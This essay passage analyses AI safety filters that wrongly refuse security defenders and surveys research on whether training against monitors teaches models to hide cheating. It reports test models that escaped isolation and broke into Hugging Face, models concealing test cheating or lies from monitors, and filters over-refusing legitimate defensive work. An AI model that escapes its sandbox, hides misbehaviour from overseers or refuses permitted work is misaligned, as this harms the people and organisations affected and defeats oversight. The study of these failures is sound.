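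These percentages are probably out of date, but safety filters still block defenders. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng describes how two leading models of mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused to help his team check its own software for security flaws. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI could not finish a hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. Anthropic intended those refusals, since SaferAI had set offensive hacking tasks, whereas Ng's team had asked for ordinary maintenance.

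### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Even an accurate filter will mostly block innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests about security, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. The filter blocks 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

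This happens because attackers are rare. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious, the same filter would stop 9,500 attacks and block 9,900 legitimate requests, so only about half of the requests it blocked would be legitimate.

Many filters score each request by how dangerous it looks and block those above a threshold the developer chooses. The table compares three thresholds for the earlier case with 100 malicious requests. The lenient one catches 80% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others, while the strict one catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5%.

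| Threshold | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 93% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 99% |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 99.8% |

As the filter gets stricter, it blocks more legitimate requests for each additional attack it stops. Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one stops 15 more attacks and blocks about 9,000 more legitimate requests, or 600 per attack. Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one stops four more attacks and blocks about 40,000 more legitimate requests, or 10,000 per attack. Blocking that many requests would be worthwhile if any of the four attacks could have killed thousands of people, but not if the attackers wanted to deface websites.

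The table also overstates the effects in both columns. Blocking a malicious request doesn't always prevent an attack, because the attacker may switch to an open model. A wrongful block may also do little damage if the defender can reword the question or do the work by hand.

A better filter would improve on all three rows. If it caught 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocked only 0.1% of the others, it would stop as many attacks as the middle threshold with a tenth of the wrongful blocks. In Wiener's terms, this would move the whole curve outward. But even a better filter couldn't use text alone to distinguish an attacker from a defender if both sent the same text.

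In June 2026, Anthropic came under pressure from both sides over Fable 5. It had warned that the model's filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reported that customers were soon complaining about refusals of innocuous questions. The 5% figure can't be compared with the figures in the table, because one session may contain many requests and some of the blocks were presumably correct.

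The US government worried instead that the safeguards blocked too little. Its short-lived export controls followed reports that users could get around the model's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure covers one technique and doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the new filter blocks. Officials who ask only about the attacks that get through will tend to push developers towards the stricter options in the table. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that the Trump administration made limits on cyber capabilities a condition of releasing US models.

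### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face without any person telling them to. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own and that it had been testing their hacking ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release, carried out much of the break-in.

OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and went looking for them. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections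 of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

On 27 June, before the breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity linked to the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI also found that its training may have rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

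Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, but the company did not know who was responsible. To find out what the intruder had touched, its security team had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the team first sent the material to leading models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

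The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. They used it to reconstruct the attack in hours, work that would usually take days. None of the stolen credentials in the log left the company. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day.

Hugging Face's disclosure does not name the models that refused. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Platformer writes that Hugging Face could not use models from OpenAI or Anthropic. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models refused, and weaker evidence that OpenAI's did.

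Reuters asked both companies whether their safeguards were hindering security work. Soni and Singh report that Anthropic did not immediately respond and OpenAI pointed to a blog post, where it said it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. OpenAI also encouraged other defenders to apply, but did not announce looser safeguards for users outside the programme.

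### Lessons people drew from the refusals

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Ng makes a similar case in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. He accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but compares a model to a hammer, whose safety depends more on how people use it than on how it was made.

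Hugging Face was more careful, stating in its disclosure that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it.

That caution is justified. The attack came from models running without their usual safeguards, and OpenAI contends in its August report that the protections on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. The incident therefore illustrates both the kind of attack that filters are meant to prevent and the way they can block defenders.

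Sacks's argument holds for skills that open models already have. By the marginal-risk test, stopping a closed model from reading an attack log achieves little when anyone can download GLM-5.2 and use it to read the log instead. The argument is much weaker for building new attacks, because the best closed models are still months ahead of open ones and a filter keeps attackers from using their more advanced skills.

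This suggests loosening filters for analyzing past attacks and keeping them tight for building new ones. Anthropic already makes part of this distinction. Simonw's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* reports that Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos, is less likely than Fable to refuse to turn a flaw into a working attack. The two uses are hard to separate in practice, because a clear explanation of how an attack worked also helps somebody who wants to repeat it.

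The refusals probably did Hugging Face little lasting damage, since the team found another model and finished quickly. But Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and hardware to run a large model, and a hospital would usually have neither. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that during an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". His business depends on open models, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong. It is easier to suspect commercial motives behind the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 organisations that the chip maker Nvidia launched after the incident. Platformer considers it mostly a lobbying effort.

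### Access for vetted defenders

The most promising remedy is tiered access, which gives users different capabilities according to who they are and what safeguards they have. The developer can then use information that the text of a request lacks. Suppose vetted defenders send half of the legitimate requests in the earlier example, and the developer exempts them from the filter. At the middle threshold, wrongful blocks would fall from 9,999 to about 5,000, and the filter would still stop 95 attacks, provided that no attacker passes the vetting or steals a vetted user's account.

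In April 2026, Anthropic began giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing. A separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security professionals other Claude models with fewer blocks. In June, Anthropic split its next model in two. The Glasswing group got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra filters, as described in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*.

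According to Anthropic's description in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, when Fable's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told about the switch. A weaker answer is usually better than none, but this doesn't help if the weaker model also refuses, as Opus apparently did with Hugging Face.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and the verification programme. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that its public models "block most cyber work" and describes three levels of access for qualifying security teams, all of which include Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) lists the levels as Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Applicants have to show who they are and what they do, and accepted uses include responding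 to incidents, analysing malware and testing systems by attacking them with permission.

The commentator claudenews (2026), in *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, describes users who need different limits: an analyst hunting for malicious software, a consultant hired to break into a client's network, and a team testing a flight system. Separate access levels let Anthropic give analysts more help without giving them all of the consultant's tools.

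Other developers have similar schemes. OpenAI runs one called Trusted Access for Cyber, and in June it made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3 through what Axios described as a tiered programme. That restriction ended when the company published the model's weights, since tiered access can last only while the developer keeps the weights private.

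Defenders also need more than access to a better model. Claudenews cites a count of 129,000 verified flaws found by Glasswing's partners, but Anthropic (2026) concedes that the project has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Security experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* consider fixing flaws the real bottleneck.

### Who is left out

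Vetting helps most when it is finished before the attack begins. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted about two days. Eight days after it ended, OpenAI announced that Hugging Face had joined its programme. That interval doesn't show how long vetting takes, because OpenAI learned of its own role only on 19 or 20 July. But even a review of a few working days would have come too late for an attack over a weekend.

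The programmes also suit some defenders much better than others. A bank with a security department can document what it does and apply in advance. A small clinic may have no security staff, and may not know about the programme until a model refuses to help. The students in the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied were doing real defensive work, but they might struggle to qualify as professionals.

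Some organisations that qualify may dislike the terms. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the exchange as closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. According to claudenews, Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can watch for misuse. This reduces privacy in general, and could be especially difficult for a company whose logs contain customers' records. The developer also decides which security research counts as responsible, and applicants it rejects may not be able to get an equally good model elsewhere.

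A developer can help some of these people by sharing the results of a model's work without giving them the model. On 8 October, Anthropic began offering free, regular security scans to open-source software projects, many of which are run by volunteers with very little money. It also announced a programme that brings its models and engineers to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. Neither offer requires volunteers or water companies to become experts in AI. However, scanning for flaws in advance won't help a victim read a log after a break-in.

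An emergency route would fill part of that gap. For example, a national cybersecurity agency could vouch for a victim within an hour, and the developer could lift the filter for that investigation only. Attackers would try to abuse this route, but impersonating a government agency is much harder than falsely claiming to be a defender in a prompt.

Until something like this exists, open models are the main fallback for people whom closed models refuse. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that had already refused its requests. Stricter rules on open weights therefore increase the harm that a closed model's wrongful refusal can do.

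### Refusals in biomedical research

Biologists have a similar problem. A researcher developing a vaccine needs to know how a virus enters human cells and evades the immune system, and so does someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the same queries could be beneficial when they come from biology researchers and dangerous when they come from malicious users.

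Fable's filters cover biology and chemistry as well as hacking. Anthropic says the switch to Opus 4.8 happens when a request is "related to" one of these fields, a much broader trigger than a request for help with a weapon. A cancer researcher with no interest in pathogens could plausibly get the weaker model's answer to an ordinary question.

The evidence on how often filters wrongly refuse scientists is much weaker than the evidence in cybersecurity. Campbell and colleagues had a large set of requests from the competition data that they knew to be legitimate. A comparable set from working laboratories would show how many useful questions the filters block. Without one, complaints from individual scientists can show that wrongful refusals occur but not how common they are. The harm is also harder to notice. A company under attack knows within minutes that a refusal has delayed it, but nobody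 can identify the patients who would have benefited if a treatment had arrived a few months sooner.

Developers still have good reasons to set a stricter threshold for dangerous biology than for hacking. Biologists can usually wait for a developer to vet their laboratory, unlike security teams responding to an attack. A harmful biology request that gets past the filter could also lead to damage that is much harder to repair. If developers offered biologists vetted access, universities and hospitals could vouch for many applicants, since these institutions already check the people who handle dangerous pathogens. Independent researchers and small laboratories in poorer countries would find it harder to get anyone to vouch for them.

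## Training away visible misbehaviour, and the risk of teaching concealment

A safety filter can stop a bad answer from reaching the user, but it doesn't change the model. Developers also train models to produce fewer bad answers. This reduces harm now, for example when a model stops insulting users or faking its test results. But training can only act on what the developer can detect. If training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it rarer, the developer loses the warning signs that would matter most in a more dangerous system.

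People worry that three practices teach models to conceal misbehaviour. Developers train models to refuse requests and to drop offensive or prejudiced wording, usually in the second case by having people or other models rate the answers. Some developers also penalise a model during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating or lying. There is direct evidence of concealment only for these monitor-based penalties. Studies of bias mostly show that training leaves some prejudice untouched, which is a different failure from concealment. The claim about refusal training is mostly inference.

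*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) counts cheating as concealed if a monitor detects it less often than overt cheating, whatever the reason. By this definition, a model can conceal its cheating without intending to deceive anyone.

A refusal is visible, so it conceals very little. The dangerous knowledge usually stays in the model's weights, but developers know that and can test for it. The closest experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave unsafely only when a prompt contained a trigger, then penalised unsafe answers to prompts without it. According to Hochberg's summary, the models came to recognise the trigger more reliably, so the training hid the behaviour instead of removing it. Safety training can therefore miss behaviour that is already hidden, but this doesn't show that teaching an ordinary model to refuse creates hidden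 behaviour.

### Prejudice that survives training

The best-known claim that training hides bias comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners hear two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked about the writer without mentioning race.

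In invented trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. GPT-4's top adjectives for writers of African American English included "suspicious" and "ignorant", even though its top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant" when the prompts asked openly about African Americans.

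Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings. On a scale from -2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives that the models openly applied to African Americans rose from -0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of the adjectives they associated with the dialect went from -1.15 to -1.03, not a significant change. The paper describes this as teaching models to conceal their racism, but the numbers support a more modest reading, that the covert prejudice was about as strong after the training as before it. Raters had presumably marked down open racism but not judgments based on dialect.

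These models are old, but later work on newer ones suggests the same. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, one before and one after the training that makes a model polite and safe. They wrote 9,232 prompts, some explicit and some implicit. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" was related to "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". An unbiased model would link "black" to the negative word half the time.

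| Type of prompt | Biased answers before training | Biased answers after training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | about 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | about 50% |

The training nearly removed the open bias but made the indirect bias much worse. To find out why, Sun and colleagues examined the internal activity of the smaller Llama 3 8B. When the context was ambiguous, the trained version tended to process "black" and "white" as colours, while the untrained version represented both meanings. They think the mechanism that suppresses racist answers doesn't activate unless the model recognises that race is involved. To test this, they copied the internal activity from a prompt plainly about race into the model's processing of the ambiguous prompts, and biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. One would expect the opposite if the model had already recognised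 race and was hiding it.

If the model treats "black" as a colour, the result is also weaker evidence of racism, because the model may link the colour to guilt and weapons through its association with villains. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time, which is below chance.

Both studies measured the effects of training that AI companies had already done. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues did the training themselves so they could see what changed. They applied three common preference-training methods to Llama 3 8B, using a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, and then repeated the dialect test. None of the methods changed the overall pattern of covert associations much, though open bias was easier to change. Results were similar when they trained for longer,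 used other ratings, or applied one of the methods to Mistral, another open model.

Developers often fine-tune a model on example answers before they train it on preferences. When Barnhart and colleagues included this step, the model's associations between dialect and personality traits shifted by an average of 0.053, compared with 0.175 without it (on a logarithmic scale where zero means no change). They conclude that the earlier fine-tuning "calcifies" biases. Rewriting the preference data in African American English shifted the associations somewhat but did not remove the pattern.

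The newest of these studies, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), examines how a model treats the user. It uses more than 24,000 responses from two open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B. Some prompts included a line such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and others put the instruction in African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore. With Gemma, stating a Black identity raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a white one. With dialect alone, refusals fell almost to zero, and the answers were blunter and more negative in tone. Qwen refused nothing, so the refusal results come from Gemma alone.

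Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but their counts suggest that most of the effect came from leaving out the stated identity rather than from the dialect. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures to answer were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Prompts that stated a Black identity produced 630 evasions, compared with 116 for prompts in African American English and 95 for prompts in standard English with no stated identity. The study is still good evidence that a safety-trained model can respond to an explicit label and treat the same person differently when the label is missing.

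In these studies, training reduced the bias that raters could recognise but left the rest unchanged, or occasionally made it worse. This harms job applicants who write in a dialect the model is biased against, and it misleads employers who rely on tests that mention race explicitly. But it doesn't create a conflict between reducing near-term harm and preventing catastrophe, because the people hurt by the remaining bias are the people the training was supposed to help. The remedy is to test for covert bias as well and train against it.

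### Why a penalty can favour concealment

Penalising what a monitor catches is riskier, because the AI then scores better when its misbehaviour goes undetected. Hochberg, who works at an institute for evolutionary science in Montpellier, set out this argument as a mathematical model in November 2026. He compares the process to the immune system, which kills the tumour cells it recognises and so favours those it doesn't.

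An AI system trains on many tasks, such as programming problems, and earns a reward of 1 for each one it completes. Some of the tasks have no honest solution, perhaps because somebody wrote a faulty test. On each task the system can work honestly, cheat overtly, cheat in a concealed way or report that the task is impossible. After discovering the cheating, the developer adds a penalty: cheating that the monitor detects now earns nothing. Cheating that it misses still earns the full reward. The average payoffs then depend on six quantities:

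- dO is the chance that the monitor detects overt cheating.
- dK is the chance that it detects concealed cheating, which is lower.
- k is the cost of cheating in any form.
- c is the extra cost of concealing it.
- e is the cost of honest work on a task that has a solution.
- w is the probability, as the system estimates it, that the task has no honest solution.

Overt cheating earns the reward unless the monitor catches it, so its average net reward is 1 - dO - k. The average for concealed cheating is 1 - dK - c - k. Honest work yields 1 - e if the task has a solution and nothing if it doesn't, for an average of (1 - w)(1 - e).

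Suppose the monitor catches 90% of overt cheating and 30% of concealed cheating (dO = 0.9, dK = 0.3). Suppose also that cheating and concealment each subtract 0.05 from the payoff, and honest work subtracts 0.2. These numbers are invented to show how the model works.

| Action | Payoff before the penalty | Payoff with the penalty | Payoff if cheating earns no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | -0.05 |
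| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.60 | -0.10 |
| Honest work, task certainly solvable | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Honest work, 50% chance that it is unsolvable | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Honest work, task certainly unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the penalty, overt cheating has the highest payoff on every task, even easy ones. With the penalty, honest work has the highest payoff on tasks that the system is confident it can solve, which is what the developer wanted. But if w is the chance that a task is unsolvable, the payoff for honest work is 0.8 × (1 - w), which falls below the 0.60 for concealed cheating once w exceeds 0.25. Above that threshold, training favours concealed cheating.

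A stricter monitor would make concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks worthless only if it caught more than 90% of such cheating. The developer could instead subtract a penalty for each detection, in addition to withholding the reward. In this example, the penalty would have to be more than twice the reward, assuming the monitor never flags honest work. If it flagged honest work as often as concealed cheating, no penalty would be large enough. A penalty also increases the advantage of concealed cheating over overt cheating.

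The penalty may also seem to work for a while. Concealed cheating is rare at first and takes time to spread, while overt cheating declines. In one of Hochberg's simulations, which used different numbers, the share of attempts that the training monitor flagged fell from 29% to 3%. The system still cheated on nearly all the unsolvable tasks, which made up 30% of the total. A second monitor, which was not used in training and was better at detecting concealed cheating, still flagged 18% of attempts.

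A second monitor, kept out of training, can help check whether the cheating has stopped. If it still flags cheating when the training monitor no longer does, the cheating has probably changed form instead. The check fails if both monitors miss the same forms of cheating. They must also be about equally good at detecting overt cheating and equally prone to false alarms, or they could disagree for other reasons.

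### Removing the reward

The last column of the table shows a better remedy. If cheating gets no reward whether or not anyone detects it, both kinds of cheating get less reward than honest work on every task, and concealment has no advantage. The developer has to fix whatever allowed cheating to be rewarded. For a programming task, that could mean locking the test files, scoring the code on tests the system has never seen and discarding problems that have no solution.

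This version lowers the near-term harm without raising the other risk, so there is no conflict wherever a developer can use it. But a developer can repair only the flaws it knows about. If it finds them through its monitor, the remaining flaws are those the monitor misses, and Hochberg concedes that repairs could therefore also favour hidden cheating.

Another option is to keep the penalty and reward the system for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In the worked example, suppose such a report earns 0.8. If the developer accepts every report without checking, reporting earns 0.8 on every task and honest work never earns more, so the system has no reason to attempt anything difficult. If the developer checks every report and gives no reward for false ones, concealed cheating is still the system's best choice when the chance that the task is unsolvable is between 25% and 75%. Checking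 one report in three works best, because honest work then earns the most when that chance is below 25% and reporting earns the most when it is above 25%. But a developer can work out what share to check only if it knows how much concealed cheating its monitor misses, and it can't learn that from the monitor's own flags.

The order in which the penalty and the reward for reports are introduced also matters. Hochberg simulated a single network learning all the tasks together. When both were introduced at the same time, concealed cheating was still the dominant behaviour on the unsolvable tasks in 50 of 100 runs. When the reward came first, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting. Since its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI has adopted part of this approach by rewarding models that correctly identify a broken task or stop safely.

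The mathematics is sound given its assumptions but, as Hochberg acknowledges, nobody has measured these costs and detection rates in a real language model. The mathematical model explains how concealment could arise but does not establish how often it does.

### Experiments on monitors and cheating

OpenAI reported the first clear case in a language model. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever a second model reading its chain of thought flagged cheating. After a limited amount of this training, the model was more capable and better behaved than one trained without the penalty. After prolonged training, it still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training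 pressure on reasoning and accept somewhat worse performance, a loss they called a "monitorability tax".

The early improvement makes the problem harder, because a company that stopped testing at that point would have had good reason to call the penalty a success.

Later experiments found the same thing in other settings. Hochberg lists nine in which researchers trained or selected a system against misbehaviour they could detect. In each, some misbehaviour became hidden or appeared elsewhere under at least some conditions. In one, penalising particular words in a model's reasoning removed the words but not the method behind them. In another, by Anthropic, a model trained to insert flaws into code learned to evade a monitor that read its code, or a single monitor that read both its code and its reasoning. When one monitor read the code and a separate one read the reasoning, and the two were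 used together, the model's reasoning no longer helped it avoid detection.

In several of these experiments, researchers deliberately rewarded the bad behaviour so they could see how a penalty changed it. These experiments show that concealment can happen when the reward for misbehaving stays in place, but they can't show how common it is in commercial training, where developers try not to reward misbehaviour at all.

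### When penalties produced honesty

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) examines when this kind of training works. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a manager asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app. The truthful answer admits a fault recorded in the model's notes, and the deceptive answer denies it.

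The researchers used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector that reads the model's internal calculations, then used the detector to help label the rest. The reward was 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for the truth and -1 for a detected lie. The best strategy was therefore to lie without being detected, as it might also be when human raters prefer a pleasant falsehood.

The result depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught. The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when it caught 57%. The rate of lying jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of lies. One would expect a sharp switch like this from Hochberg's model, since training settles on whichever behaviour is rewarded most.

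Those figures come from a method in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, so it can discover lies that succeed. Cundy and Gleave also tried a method that learns only from fixed pairs of answers, and the rate of lying stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy. The third influence was regularisation, a term in the training that penalises a model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. If the earlier version is honest, strong regularisation keeps the model close to honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, stronger regularisation brought the rate of lying towards zero.

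These results are encouraging but rest on narrow evidence. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, their developer had already trained them to be honest, and all the tests used one set of examples. Cundy and Gleave note that detectors get more accurate as models grow, but that larger models may need fewer examples to learn which lies evade detection. They also doubt that leading companies could use such strong regularisation, because modern training for reasoning models uses less and less of it.

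Updating the detector during training may also help. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of harmfulness or dishonesty. When the probes stayed fixed during training, the models soon evaded them and kept misbehaving. When the researchers kept retraining the probes as the model changed, harmful answers became much rarer and honesty improved. Afterwards, a new probe could still detect the unwanted property about as well as before.

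The models trained this way seldom refused harmful requests. They often reinterpreted the requests as innocent ones, for example by answering a request for bomb-making instructions with a harmless recipe. That is safe, but it isn't quite what "aligned" suggests, and a user with a legitimate question could find it maddening.

Simple penalties have also worked when the misbehaviour was easy to spot. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat in programming environments and then began to misbehave in other ways. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the models behave well in chats but not when they worked as agents. Using a classifier to detect and penalise cheating during training prevented both the cheating and the other misbehaviour. The cheating was blatant, so the classifier probably missed little of it.

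Hochberg's own reanalysis of data from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque and colleagues, also gives some support to the use of penalties. The data come from many training runs in which a model was rewarded for passing a visible programming test while the researchers held back further tests. A much better result on the visible test than on the hidden ones suggests that the code satisfies the visible test without doing the job. The runs differed in how heavily they penalised signs of deception.

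| Strength of the penalty | Runs with a gap above 30 percentage points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 46 of 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 31 of 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 13 of 90 | 14% |

Large gaps became steadily rarer as the penalty rose. If penalties had mainly taught models to hide their cheating, these gaps should have stayed common, because the held-back tests measure the code itself and don't depend on the monitor's judgement.

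The comparison is limited because an honest programming error can also create a gap, and a model that fails every test has no gap. The penalty also applied from the start of each run, whereas in the mathematical model it is added after cheating has become established. Still, the data are evidence against any simple claim that more punishment means more hidden cheating.

A low score from the monitor also proves little. Of the 266 runs with a penalty, 119 ended with a low deception score. In 75 of those, the share of answers that passed the visible test was still more than 10 percentage points higher than the share that passed all the tests. A second check, which used a frozen copy of the original model to read the same answers, reduced the 119 to 67, but 33 of those still had such a gap. All 33 came from runs with weak regularisation. Penalties made cheating rarer overall, but the model still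 cheated in many of the runs with low deception scores.

### Reasoning graded by accident

Companies sometimes accidentally put training pressure on a model's reasoning. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during reinforcement learning for some of its recent models, the programs that graded the answers could also read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored about 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found the mistake after building a system to search its training runs for this kind of exposure.

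OpenAI concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage, for two main reasons. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a general measure of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning stayed roughly constant during the affected training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, the company repeated the training without the error and got the same result on that measure.

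The safety organisation Redwood Research saw a draft and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* ("CoT" means chain of thought and "RL" means reinforcement learning). Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused about the risk of releasing these models.

The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those cases. The mentions could disappear during training while the general measure stayed flat, because the rest of the reasoning would look the same. Redwood Research estimated perhaps a 3% chance that training had suppressed this or other worrying content. If it had, a monitor would probably still notice the model trying to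 do something damaging, but OpenAI would have lost early evidence that the model had bad aims.

A small share of the training could still matter. Redwood Research points out that the training is so large that even a tiny fraction of it may exceed the amount used in almost any published experiment on this question. OpenAI knows that amount but treats it as a commercial secret. It did describe tests in which various amounts of such pressure failed to change the reasoning, but these looked at more ordinary properties than rare confessions. In the reviewer's view, someone who assumed that OpenAI had picked its evidence selectively would have no reason to be convinced.

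Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, also by Redwood Research, reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward calculation. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought near the end of its training, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures then. Nobody has shown that either company's models learned to conceal anything. But if developers can't reliably tell what they are training on, a policy of not training on chains of thought protects less than it seems to.

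### Presentable or informative reasoning

Developers still have good reasons to clean up a chain of thought that users can read. Unpolished reasoning may contain slurs, private details from a document, or a false accusation that the model drops two lines later. A company that offers a homework helper to children can't ignore that. Training the model to reason politely would reduce those harms, but it would also teach the model that some thoughts shouldn't appear in the text that monitors read.

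The strict view is that nobody should train on a model's reasoning or internal activity. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 statement of it: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." It also quotes a reply from the researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to forbid this for a model's internals when people accept it for the model's answers.

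The essay cautiously agrees with Nanda. It suggests using some measures for training and reserving others for evaluation, since a developer learns much more from a measure the model has never trained on. That seems right, and it fits the experiments better than a total ban would. But the chain of thought is a poor measure to train on, because it is one of the few places where a model's aims may appear in plain language, and a developer that makes it unreliable can't easily reverse the damage.

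OpenAI seems to agree. According to Hochberg, it leaves the rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training attempt, because it fears teaching models to hide their misbehaviour. The model therefore continues to earn rewards for behaviour the company knows is bad, and users may get a model that cuts corners more often. Reducing near-term harm then conflicts with preventing catastrophe, at least until the developer finds and fixes whatever caused the behaviour to be rewarded.

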